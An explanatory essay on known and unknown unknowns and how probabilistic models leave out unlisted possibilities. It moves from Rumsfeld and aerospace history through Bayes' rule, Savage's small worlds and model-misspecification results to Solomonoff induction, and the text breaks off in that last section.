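# Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns: What Probabilistic Models Leave Out

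## Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and what a probability model contains

A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that people are aware of, and an unknown unknown is one they have not noticed. American aerospace engineers used both phrases before Donald Rumsfeld, then the United States Secretary of Defense, made them widely known in 2002. They have since become shorthand in a dispute about probability. On one influential view, an ideally rational reasoner assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the best average result. Critics object that a reasoner can assign probabilities only to possibilities that somebody has listed, so the ideal covers known unknowns but offers no guidance on anything missing from the list. Defenders reply that the list can be complete, or that a sensible reasoner can allow for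 whatever it omits.

### From aerospace contracts to a Pentagon briefing

American weapons projects of the 1960s regularly ran late and over budget, and in 1968 the Aerospace Industries Association sponsored a study that offered an explanation. According to the historical office of the US Secretary of Defense, one participant, Hudson Drake of the contractor North American Rockwell, argued that contractors can estimate with considerable precision the cost of technical problems they know about and expect to solve, but that nobody can estimate the cost of "unanticipated unknowns". On the C-5A transport aircraft, for example, steel brakes proved inadequate and engineers had to develop new ones made of beryllium.

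Contractors had an obvious interest in this argument, and the same history gives some reason to be cautious about it. People can call something an "unknown unknown" when they knew about it and left it out of the estimate. Between June 1966 and January 1968, the cost estimate for the Mark II, an electronics system for the F-111 fighter-bomber, rose from $425 million to $1.09 billion. A Pentagon official who reviewed the project found no sign of major unexpected problems. He or she put part of the blame on cost expectations that both the Air Force and the contractor should have known were unrealistic.

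Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found the phrase in 1969 Senate hearings on defence spending, when engineers were already shortening it to "unk-unk". From there it spread to military, government and corporate use, according to Double-Tongued Dictionary's *unk-unk* entry. Krieger, in *Riding Uncertainty*, says the word came from the experience of aerospace engineers who had systematically analysed "all" the contingencies and then met ones they had not imagined.

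At a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002, a reporter asked Rumsfeld whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, since some reports said there was none (CNN, *Pentagon Briefing*, 2002). Rumsfeld answered that besides known knowns and known unknowns there are unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that these tend to be the difficult ones. Another reporter asked whether the Iraqi link was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld would not say. By the definitions that follow, it was a known unknown, because everyone in the room could state both possible answers. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld recalled hearing a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when the two served on a commission on ballistic missile threats. The commissioners worried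 that intelligence briefers were treating a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened.

### The parts of a probabilistic model

Suppose a robot stops in front of a doorway and has to work out whether the door is open. Its model starts from a state space, the list of possible states of the world that it assigns probabilities to. Here the list has two entries, "open" and "closed". Each entry gets a probability between 0 and 1, and the two must add up to 1. Before the robot looks, it has no reason to favour either entry, so each gets 0.5. These starting probabilities are the prior.

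The robot carries a lidar, a sensor that sends out pulses of laser light and detects what comes back. The sensor is imperfect, so on each pulse it detects no obstacle with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if the door is closed. These probabilities of the data, given each entry on the list, are called likelihoods.

Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihoods into a posterior, the belief that the robot should hold after the data. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the rule for a single "no obstacle" reading is:

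P(open | reading) = P(reading | open) × P(open) ÷ [P(reading | open) × P(open) + P(reading | closed) × P(closed)]

The top line is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The bottom line adds the corresponding figure for "closed", 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, which brings it to 0.50. The posterior for "open" is therefore 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9. Because the bottom line is a sum over everything on the list, dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Evidence moves probability between entries on the list without changing the total.

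Odds are easier to use when there are several readings. The prior odds of open to closed are 1 to 1. Each "no obstacle" reading is nine times as probable with an open door as with a closed one, so each multiplies the odds by nine, provided that the readings are independent. Independence here means that, for a given state of the door, an error in one reading does not change the probability of an error in the next. After three such readings the odds are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, and the probability of "open" is 729 ÷ 730, about 0.9986.

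To choose an action based on this belief, the robot also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. It calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the probability of each entry on the list by the utility of the action's outcome if that entry is true, then adding the results. Under the theory, the robot should choose the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose waiting has a utility of zero, passing through the doorway has a positive utility and hitting a closed door has a negative one. At odds of 729 to 1 that the door is open, driving on has a higher expected utility than waiting unless the collision is at least 729 times as bad as the passage is good.

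### Why philosophers treat the model as an ideal

A normative model describes how an ideal reasoner should believe and choose. Evidence that people or machines do otherwise does not refute it, any more than mistakes in addition refute arithmetic. But it does need some argument for why reasoners should follow it. *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical book by Steele and Stefánsson on reasoning with limited awareness, sets out the usual arguments.

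The simplest is the Dutch book argument. It treats a person's degree of belief in a proposition as the share of the stake they would pay for a bet on it. Someone who believes "the door is open" to degree 0.7 and "the door is closed" to degree 0.6 will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the door is open, and 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it is closed. Together the tickets cost $1.30 and pay back $1.00 whether the door is open or closed, so the person is certain to lose 30 cents. A set of bets can guarantee such a loss if and only if the person's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Supporters of the ideal, who call themselves Bayesians, defend Bayes' rule with a companion argument about bets made before and after the evidence arrives. Other arguments don't involve money. One shows that for any set of beliefs that breaks the laws of probability, some other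 set that obeys them would be closer to the truth however the world turned out.

The case for expected utility rests mainly on representation theorems. These start with a person's ranking of options and require it to meet certain consistency conditions, such as transitivity, which says that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C. If the ranking meets all the conditions, we can describe the person as having probabilities and utilities and ranking options by expected utility. Anyone who accepts the conditions is therefore committed to ranking options in a way that fits this description.

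These arguments concern internal consistency. Steele and Stefánsson point out that a person could be extremely confident that the moon is made of green cheese and still satisfy every law of probability. The arguments also take the list of possibilities as given. The holder of the two tickets above is sure to lose because the door must be either open or closed, but consistency alone cannot settle whether "open" and "closed", as the model uses them, cover every case. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that standard decision theory applies only once somebody has framed the problem, and that it does not explain how to respond when the frame leaves out something that matters.

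### Unknown relative to what?

Within a model, a known unknown is a question whose possible answers the model lists without settling which is true. One example is whether the door is open. Another is whether the last reading was an error, since the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 allow for errors. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the model does not list. The label is always relative to a given model, because another model may include that possibility, and the people who built the first may be well aware of it. David Barnhart, in the exchange to which Lighter was replying, made a similar point about people when he said that black holes were once an unknown unknown and that what is unknown to one group may be familiar to another.

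In the example so far, the robot's model works as intended because the true state of the door is one of the possibilities it lists. If the door is closed, three "no obstacle" readings in a row will occur about once in a thousand attempts. Later readings will soon correct the mistake, since each "obstacle" reading divides the odds that the door is open by nine. The model allows for errors like these, but not for a closed glass door that lets the pulses through.

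Designers leave possibilities out of a model for different reasons. They omit some for convenience. For example, they know that a door can stand ajar, but they might leave that out because the doors in this building shut themselves and a longer list means more computation. Other possibilities are common knowledge, but the designers fail to think of them. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a person who carefully compares careers on pay, hours and prestige but forgets about health. Still other possibilities are missing because nobody has conceived of them. Before the late nineteenth century, no one could have listed the electron because no one had the concept.

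Bayes' rule gives an unlisted possibility no probability, whatever the reason for its absence, but the reason affects how these omissions can be repaired. The designers can restore a possibility they left out deliberately if they accept the extra computation. Finding an oversight takes someone else checking the model. No colleague can point out a possibility that nobody has conceived, and the first sign of it may be that something goes wrong.

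It can be hard to tell whether decision-makers overlooked a possibility or could not have considered it. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the effect of burning coal on the climate played no part in the decision. Scientists had discovered during the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the planet, but the idea became widely known only in the 1970s. Steele and Stefánsson do not draw a sharp line between the two kinds of case. They count a reasoner as aware of a possibility only if the reasoner could factor it into the decision there and then, without further evidence or reflection, so absent-mindedness and missing concepts both count as limited awareness.

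An omission does not always do harm. The book's opening example is a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist assigns a probability of 0.9 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.1 to it not doing so, but never considers that the moth might turn to native plants and become a pest itself. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it eradicated the cactus, though some of the other predators the country imported turned out worse.

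### Chance, ignorance and Knight's distinction

Writers on risk often divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, as with a die that nobody has yet thrown. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance of something already settled, such as the result of a die hidden under a cup. The robot faces both, because its model treats a false reading on the next pulse as chance, and the robot does not know whether the door is open. Both are known unknowns because the model has probabilities for them. An unlisted possibility is also a form of ignorance in the everyday sense, but the model has no probability for it.

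The economist Frank Knight made a different distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can assign a numerical probability to an event, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. Many writers equate Knight's uncertainty with unknown unknowns. Jaffe, in *Knightian Uncertainty*, objects that the term fails to distinguish events that people can name but have no good probability for from events that nobody thought to include.

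Data can largely correct a bad prior, but no number of readings will add a third entry to the list through Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot's designers have no idea how often this door stands open and pick a prior of 0.1 where 0.5 would have been better. The prior odds are then 1 to 9. Three "no obstacle" readings raise them to 81 to 1, which gives "open" a probability of about 0.988, close to the 0.9986 that the better prior would have given.

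Many Bayesians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty altogether. *Risk and uncertainty* defends their position, arguing that nobody knows for certain that a die is fair and nobody is wholly without evidence about a new virus. Anyone would sooner bet that the virus will kill between zero and a million people than that it will kill more than a trillion. On this view, probabilities lie on a continuum from well-founded to flimsy, and a flimsy one is better than none. The argument is persuasive for events that people have already named. But a person can only offer odds on a virus after thinking of one, so the argument does not help with possibilities that nobody has thought of.

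### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory of expected utility its best-known modern form in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In the earlier version by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the probabilities were given as part of the problem, as they are in a lottery. Savage let the probabilities be the reasoner's own, but he was frank that the list of possible states of the world was still given.

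Savage explained the limits of the approach with two proverbs, which his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). The theory follows "Look before you leap": the reasoner surveys every contingency in advance and settles on a plan. The opposite is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Savage wrote that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess by following the first proverb literally. This seems to be impossible for different reasons in the two cases. The rules of chess fix every possible game, but there are too many to go through, while nobody can say what a complete list of contingencies for a picnic would contain.

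Savage therefore confined the theory to what he called small worlds, simplified state spaces on which a person can work out a decision. The robot's two states, "open" and "closed", form a very small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* restates the idea through the proverbs, calling a world small if people can always look before they leap and large if it has some bridges they cannot cross until they come to them.

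Savage left the choice of a good small world largely to skill. In a passage quoted in Meaningness' *The probability of green cheese*, he suggested that the selection may be "a matter of judgement and experience" for which no one can state complete and precise principles. According to Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage called applying the theory outside a small world "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Binmore complains that modern Bayesians act as though Savage's theory were the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

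## The critics' case: a model spreads belief only over what it represents

Critics of probabilistic modelling argue that Savage's warning about small worlds matters because, outside games, no designer can make a small world complete. Whether an action succeeds depends on more conditions than anyone could list. Bayes' rule and expected utility use only the listed possibilities, so a missing one has no influence on the choice of action, however likely or disastrous it may be.

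Defenders of the ideal accept the last step, which describes the mathematics. They dispute the claim that no list can be complete, and how much follows if it is true.

### Conditions nobody can finish listing

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, ran into the problem while trying to express everyday knowledge in formal logic. The writer David Chapman retells McCarthy's example in Meaningness, an online book. A person who finds a rowboat at a river can usually cross, but not if the oars are missing, the hull has a hole or the boat is locked to the dock. McCarthy wrote in 1980 that a full statement of the conditions would need "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications", and that anyone could still think of more. Researchers call this the qualification problem.

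In ordinary logic, a single exception makes a general rule false. Chapman thinks that treating "usually" as a probability between 0 and 1 solves only part of this problem. A careful traveller could anticipate a missing oar and give it a probability, but would not anticipate that somebody had filled the boat with electric eels. The example is a little awkward, because anyone who has read it can now give the eels a probability too. Critics can't give an example of a possibility that nobody has thought of, so they can only point to past surprises and argue that there will be more.

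*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich's (2017) presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, applied the argument to machines. A car engine with fuel, a charged battery and working parts will start, but only if there is no potato in the tail pipe. This example illustrates the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed. Dietterich paired it with the ramification problem, which is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action either. The conservationist who releases a moth without considering native plants has run into this second problem.

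Dietterich also argued that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. In machine learning, the error rate depends roughly on the model's complexity divided by the amount of training data. Suppose the robot's designers add entries for a door that is ajar, a curtain and a mirror. They must then estimate a prior and a likelihood for each from the same number of trial runs, so every estimate gets worse. Designers therefore have to leave out some possibilities to learn anything reliable about the rest.

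### The closed world of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the field's basic mathematical framework excludes unknown unknowns from the start. That framework is the Markov decision process. It consists of:

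- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions that the agent can take;
- a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and earlier history makes no difference. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

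G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The basic version assumes that the agent can see which state it is in. The robot at the doorway cannot, so its task is a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds the probability of each observation in each state. The likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 are such probabilities. Both versions begin with a set of states, and the transition probabilities out of any state must add up to 1 over that set, so none is left for reaching a state that the designers did not include.

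Lehman and colleagues criticise several other assumptions. Researchers usually assume that an agent will work in the same world it trained in. They also divide training into separate episodes, so a robot that wears out its motors in one episode is not penalised for it in the next. Discounting makes distant outcomes almost irrelevant. If γ is 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its full value. Of these assumptions, only that of an unchanging world concerns missing possibilities. Designers can know about motor wear, for example, and still choose a framework that ignores it.

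Researchers have relaxed the framework in many ways. Bounded-parameter versions, for example, use a range for each transition probability instead of a single value. Lehman and colleagues reply that someone must still specify in advance what can vary and by how much.

### The robot and the glass door

Now suppose the door is closed and made of glass. The laser pulses pass through it, so the lidar reports "no obstacle" with probability 0.9, just as it would if the door were open. The robot takes three readings and all are clear. As before, it calculates odds of 729 to 1 that the door is open, a probability of 0.9986.

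Passing through the doorway has a utility of +1, a collision has a utility of −100, and waiting has a utility of 0. The expected utility of driving on is:

(729/730 × 1) + (1/730 × −100) = 629/730, or about +0.86

This is better than waiting, so the robot drives into the glass.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1 probability of a clear reading when the door is closed holds only for doors that reflect laser light. The error can be described as a wrong likelihood, since a glass door is still a closed door, or as an incomplete list of states. The two descriptions are equivalent because "closed" in the model means "closed by something the lidar can detect", which makes a closed glass door a third state.

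The robot also treats its three readings as independent, so it gives three false readings in a row a probability of one in a thousand. But glass that let the first pulse through will let the next two through too. A clear reading is as probable with closed glass as with an open door, so the robot can't tell them apart however many lidar readings it takes.

Extra caution about the sensor does not help much. Suppose the designers allow for a range of sensor quality and plan for the worst case, using 0.8 and 0.2 in place of 0.9 and 0.1. Each clear reading now multiplies the odds by four. After three readings the odds are 64 to 1 and the expected utility of driving on is about −0.55, so the robot waits for a fourth. That reading raises the odds to 256 to 1 and the expected utility to about +0.61, and the robot drives into the glass. The designers could have prevented this by widening the range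 for closed doors to include 0.9, but they would have had reason to only if they had thought of something like glass.

Using many robots does not spread the risk either, since every robot with this model will fail at this door. Lehman and colleagues make the same point about automated cars. A developer may test one policy and find that failures are rare, then install it in hundreds of cars that all meet the same unusual weather on the same day.

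### How strong a conclusion?

Critics draw weaker and stronger conclusions from failures like this one. The weakest is that probabilistic models need to be supplemented. A stronger one is that they fail without warning, and the strongest is that they can be worse than useless.

Dietterich, who holds the mild view, concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world, so engineers need other safeguards alongside probability, including ways to detect that a model has failed. Chapman accepts at least this much. In Meaningness he lists six claims for probability, from weak to strong. He endorses the weakest, that probabilistic methods are extremely valuable in some situations, and rejects the rest, including the claims that probability is a complete theory of uncertainty or of rationality. Savage could have agreed with much of this, since he confined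 his own theory to small worlds.

The robot's case supports the view that models fail without warning. According to its model, three clear readings in a row have a probability of (0.5 × 0.729) + (0.5 × 0.001), or 0.365, and no other sequence of three readings is more probable, so the data don't look odd. Shannon entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 1 bit when the robot gives "open" and "closed" equal probability, and about 0.015 bits after the third reading, so the robot is least uncertain just before the crash. *Certainly Strange*, a research summary from cognitive science, argues that entropy and ignorance are fundamentally different. To register ignorance, a reasoner would have to compare the probabilities of concepts in its model with those of concepts outside it, but the model assigns no probabilities to concepts outside it.

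In real systems, low confidence sometimes gives a weak warning that an input fits none of the model's categories. Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a program to identify freshwater insects from photographs, to help monitor the health of streams. It learned 54 groups of insects and did well on new pictures of them. But nets pulled from a stream also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the program had to place every image in one of its 54 categories. The researchers hoped it would be less confident about these unfamiliar objects, so they tried rejecting any image it classified with low confidence. When they set the threshold so that the two error rates were equal, the program rejected more than 20% of the known insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects. Dietterich reasonably considered this unacceptable, but the program's confidence did carry some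 information about novelty.

Chapman's example is a thought experiment in which a colleague abroad tells an astronomer about an odd explosion in a small lunar crater. The astronomer points a telescope at the crater, and the telescope's software compares the crater's light with a database of known materials and reports "green cheese, with probability 0.9837". The astronomer does not believe it, and suspects that a cleaner dropped a crumb of cheese on a lens. Then the astronomer remembers that it is April Fools' Day, so a colleague may have tampered with the software. Finally, the astronomer recalls a radio interview in which the Chinese space agency promised a "special surprise", and wonders whether somebody has exploded a cheese bomb on the Moon.

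The sensible degree of belief changes at every step although the data stay the same. A Bayesian could correctly reply that a better model, with a tiny prior for lunar cheese and entries for dirty lenses and pranks, would have avoided this mistake. But the warning came from the astronomer's wider knowledge, which somebody would have had to put into the software beforehand.

The critics' strongest conclusion is that a model can leave its user worse off than having no model. Lehman and colleagues say that people who formalise a risk and then optimise against it can reduce the risk they measure while increasing the risk they face. They cite the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, which resulted at least partly from models that assumed defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated. Lenders who trusted the models had reason to take on more of those loans than they otherwise would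 have.

Whether a model is worse than useless depends on how often the missing possibility turns up and how much harm it does. The baseline here is a robot that never moves and so always scores zero. If a fraction g of the occasions when the lidar gives three clear readings involve closed glass doors, and the rest fit the model, the average utility of driving on is 0.86 × (1 − g) − 100 × g. This falls below zero once g exceeds about 0.0085, or one occasion in 117. In a building where glass doors are rarer than that, the robot does better with its faulty model than by staying still. This is consistent with Meaningness, where Chapman writes that leaving out unknown factors "always risks" making an analysis worse than useless, but allows that in many practical cases the difficulties are no big deal.

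A mathematical result in Owhadi and Scovel's *When Bayesian Inference Shatters* (2013) seems to support the harshest view. For any Bayesian model with a fixed set of parameters, and any amount of data, there is another model arbitrarily close to it that leads to the opposite conclusion. One measure of distance they use is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. They conclude that, without a separate analysis of accuracy, a Bayesian estimate for a complex system has no better guarantee than an arbitrary pick from the range of possible values.

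The theorem is about guarantees, however, and a method can work well without one. It shows that a contrary model exists nearby, but not that a sensible person would choose it. Bayesian methods have also succeeded in practice. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner's *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, though frank about the approach's weaknesses, mentions the cracking of the Enigma cipher and the search for the wreck of Air France Flight 447. These successes are hard to reconcile with the idea that such models are generally worse than useless, though they don't help anyone tell in advance which model will fail.

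### More data may not help

More readings largely corrected the bad prior in the previous section, but they do not correct a bad list in the same way. Suppose the glass door has a steel frame and handle that reflect some of the pulses, so that readings are clear with probability 0.6. Neither entry on the robot's list fits this door. In 100 readings, the robot would expect about 90 clear ones if the door were "open" and about 10 if it were "closed", but it gets about 60. The 40 or so "obstacle" readings cancel the same number of clear ones, leaving about 20. With 20 left, the odds in favour of "open" are 9²⁰ to 1, or about 12 billion billion to 1.

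The reason is that Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses only with each other. Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis P is from the true process P* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P* ‖ P) = Σ P*(x) × ln[P*(x) ÷ P(x)]

The sum runs over all possible readings x, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives every reading its true probability, and it grows as the predictions get worse. For "open", it is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. For "closed", it is about 0.75. Each reading therefore adds, on average, the difference of 0.44 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of "open". As readings accumulate, the total grows without limit and "open" ends up with nearly all the probability. This outcome depends on the difference between the divergences and not on their size, so it would be the same if they were 10.31 and 10.75.

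Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the listed hypotheses that are closest to the truth in this sense, however far off they are. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much richer models, again under conditions.

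If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, belief may never settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a fair coin and a model in which the probability of heads must be either 0.2 or 0.8. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, but in more than a third of runs of 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will differ by ten or more. A difference of ten gives odds of about a million to one in favour of one hypothesis over the other.

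Grünwald and van Ommen tested whether these results are reassuring when a model is only slightly wrong, since its closest hypothesis should then be a good one. They used simulated data and linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other variables plus random noise. Only four variables affected the outcome, each with a weight of 0.1. The analysis did not have this information, and had to weigh models that used anywhere from none to all of the candidate variables. There were 50 candidates in one version and 100 in another. When the data met every assumption of the model, Bayesian inference did very well, regardless of the number of candidates.

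The researchers then broke the assumption that the noise has the same spread everywhere. For each data point, the simulation tossed a fair coin. On heads, it set every variable and the outcome to exactly zero. On tails, it generated the point as before but with twice the noise variance, so the average variance stayed the same. The correct weights were still on the list. The zero points lie exactly where those weights predict, so they look harmless.

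They did a great deal of damage. With samples of up to about 100 points, the average squared error over 30 runs was roughly three times what the best listed hypothesis would have achieved. The Bayesian analysis favoured needlessly complicated models and overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. It recovered only with much larger samples, and recovery took more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50.

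This happens because a Bayesian prediction averages over many hypotheses, and the average can behave unlike any of them. In this experiment, a mixture of bad hypotheses captured the disappearance of noise at zero, which no single hypothesis could. The mixture therefore scored well on the measure Bayes' rule uses, the probability given to the observed data, even though its weights were poor. The result contradicts what Grünwald and van Ommen call the "folk wisdom" that belief under a wrong model gathers around the closest hypothesis, but it doesn't contradict the theorems, which need stronger conditions when the model is wrong.

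Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge the limits of their experiment and call its set-up "very 'evilly chosen'". In the published version (2017), they add that a finite simulation cannot prove that the error would last forever with an unlimited number of variables, and that the effect is smaller when the easy points vary a little and lie elsewhere. Their remedy, giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, worked well in these experiments, though they acknowledge in the supplementary material that it does not solve every problem of this kind. Several standard alternatives to Bayesian inference, including some forms of cross-validation, did badly on the same data. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the dangers of a wrong model than about a special weakness of Bayes' rule.

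It also differs from the glass door in that every statistician knows about unequal noise, and the correct weights were on the list throughout. Omitting a detail can do serious harm even when nobody was trying to learn about it.

### What the arguments for probability take for granted

The arguments for probability do not rule out these confident mistakes, which an incomplete list can cause. All of them take the list as given, though in different ways.

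The Dutch book argument treats beliefs as irrational if a bookmaker can use them to guarantee the bettor a loss in every state on the bettor's own list. By this test, the robot's beliefs are perfectly rational. After three clear readings, it would pay up to 99.86 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the door is open. A bookmaker who can see the glass could sell it such tickets and win every time, but only by using knowledge that the robot lacks. An open door is still on the robot's list, and in that state the robot would profit.

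Cox's theorem, named after the physicist Richard Cox, starts instead with numbers for how plausible various propositions are. It sets conditions on how the plausibility of a compound proposition depends on its parts, and shows that the numbers must then follow the laws of probability. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that a rigorous proof needs further technical assumptions. They consider the most controversial condition to be that every plausibility is a real number, which implies that a reasoner can always compare any two propositions. This is a demanding assumption for a reasoner who has formed no opinion on either. The theorem also cannot apply to a proposition the reasoner has never formulated, because there is nothing to assign a number to.

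In Savage's theory, an action is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. For example, "drive on" leads to safe passage if the door is open and a collision if it is closed. The reasoner must be able to rank all such actions, and the theorem derives probabilities and utilities from the ranking. If the list of states leaves out a closed glass door, "drive on" has no outcome for that case, so the risk of hitting the glass cannot affect the ranking.

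The case for Bayes' rule has a similar gap. Bruinsma and colleagues quote the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who observed that learning does not always mean becoming certain of something the learner already believed to some degree. Someone who discovers that a door can be transparent to lidar may have given that possibility no belief at all beforehand. Bayes' rule specifies how to update on a reading, but only one the model already allowed for.

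These objections limit what the justifications can achieve, but they do not refute them. The justifications establish what consistency requires of a reasoner who has a list of possibilities. They do not imply that a consistent reasoner will do well with a bad list, and critics have not shown that an inconsistent one would do better. Bruinsma and colleagues say that the gaps in the formal arguments do not worry them much. They worry more that small inaccuracies in a model can greatly change its conclusions, and they recommend trying different assumptions and revising the model accordingly.

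### Where the critics overreach

The argument about missing possibilities applies to explicit models in general, not only probabilistic ones. A robot that uses no probabilities and follows the rule "go after three clear readings" will hit the same glass door. Meaningness acknowledges that frequentist statistics, the main rival to the Bayesian approach, has a slightly different form of the same problem, which arose first in formal logic. To make a case against probability in particular, the critics would need an alternative that handles missing possibilities better. Lehman and colleagues propose learning from biological evolution, which has produced robust organisms without any formal model of risk.

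The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they gave a probability to "every conceivable event". Lehman and colleagues, who quote this remark, ask how a caveman could have estimated the year someone would invent the graphics processor. The example is effective against Friedman's claim if "conceivable" means conceivable by anyone at any time. If it means conceivable by the person in question, the claim may be true but does not cover the cases the critics care about.

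Modern neural networks also complicate the argument, because a language model trained on much of the internet has no written list of states and produces an answer to almost any input. Lehman and colleagues concede that broad training data and large networks' ability to generalise from it cover a surprisingly wide range of situations, but they doubt that this is enough for truly new ones. Suppose a network has learned to separate edible from deadly mushrooms by the size and thickness of the cap. It may classify an unfamiliar species as edible because its cap is similar to those of safe ones, when the sensible course is to leave it alone.

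Some of their evidence soon became dated. In January 2025, they cited ARC, a set of puzzles designed to require newly learned skills, as a test that had defeated language models until recently. Later models have also improved quickly on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Training can evidently prepare a system for many tasks that its designers never individually listed. Still, nothing in the mathematics guarantees good behaviour on the next unfamiliar input.

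One of Chapman's arguments fails as he first states it. In Meaningness he imagines adding up the probabilities of everything that could stop someone crossing the river. A missing oar might get 0.01, a hole in the boat about the same, and a broken arm 0.001. He says that because there are always more possibilities, the total will "eventually exceed 1.0", and anyone who stops before then will have underestimated the chance of failure. But an endless list of positive numbers can have a small total. The series 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, halving each time, never adds up to more than 0.02. The mishaps can also overlap, since a boat with a hole may be missing an oar as well, so their probabilities could add up to more than 1 without breaking any law of probability.

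The other half of the argument still holds. Anyone who stops listing early and treats everything else as impossible will underestimate the chance of failure, and an entry for "something else" is only as accurate as the probability assigned to it. Chapman admits in a footnote that probabilities could shrink fast enough to keep the total below 1. He calls the procedure artificial, doubts that it could produce justifiable priors, and says he knows of nobody who advocates it. Yet the most ambitious defence of the Bayesian ideal assigns shrinking probabilities of this kind to an infinite list meant to leave nothing out.

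## First defence: a hypothesis space that leaves nothing out

The robot at the glass door had only two hypotheses on its list, so a defender of the Bayesian ideal can blame the list rather than probability theory. On this defence, an ideal reasoner would start with every hypothesis that a computer program can express and use the evidence to weigh them. Nobody has to think of the hypotheses in advance, because a machine can generate all programs in order of length. Even before anyone had the concept of an electron, a list of all programs would have included some that correctly predict how electric sparks behave.

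Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, published a method of this kind in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it formally solves the problem of new hypotheses because the list already contains every reasonable one. Their main argument is that every known physical system follows rules a computer could carry out. This assumption is far weaker than any the robot's designers made.

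### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's method uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Programs and observations are both strings of 0s and 1s. The robot, for example, might record a clear lidar reading as 1 and an obstacle as 0. Any program whose output begins with the observations so far is a hypothesis about what produced them and what will come next.

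A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This preference for simplicity follows from treating all input strings alike, so it isn't arbitrary. Suppose every string of 100 bits is equally likely to go into the machine, and a certain program takes up only the first 20 bits. The other 80 make no difference, so 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings run that program, a share of 2⁻²⁰. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as combining two old principles: Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the evidence, and William of Occam's preference for simple ones.

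The probability of a string x is then the total weight of the programs that produce it:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

The sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out copies that differ only in unused bits at the end. The programs' shares do not overlap, so the total cannot exceed 1, however many programs there are. This answers Chapman's worry about endless lists and gives a reason for the shrinking probabilities.

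To make a prediction, the reasoner drops every program that the observations have contradicted and compares the weights of the rest. Suppose three programs remain, with lengths of 20, 21 and 23 bits, so their weights are in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1. If the 20-bit and 23-bit programs print 1 next and the 21-bit program prints 0, the probability of a 1 is 9/13, or about 0.69.

Some hypotheses involve chance, such as a sensor that is wrong one time in ten. A second version of the formula therefore mixes probability distributions, giving each distribution μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Here K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The two versions agree up to a constant factor.

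### Why no computable rival stays ahead

The mixture contains a term for every computable distribution, and no term is negative. It is therefore at least as large as any single term:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

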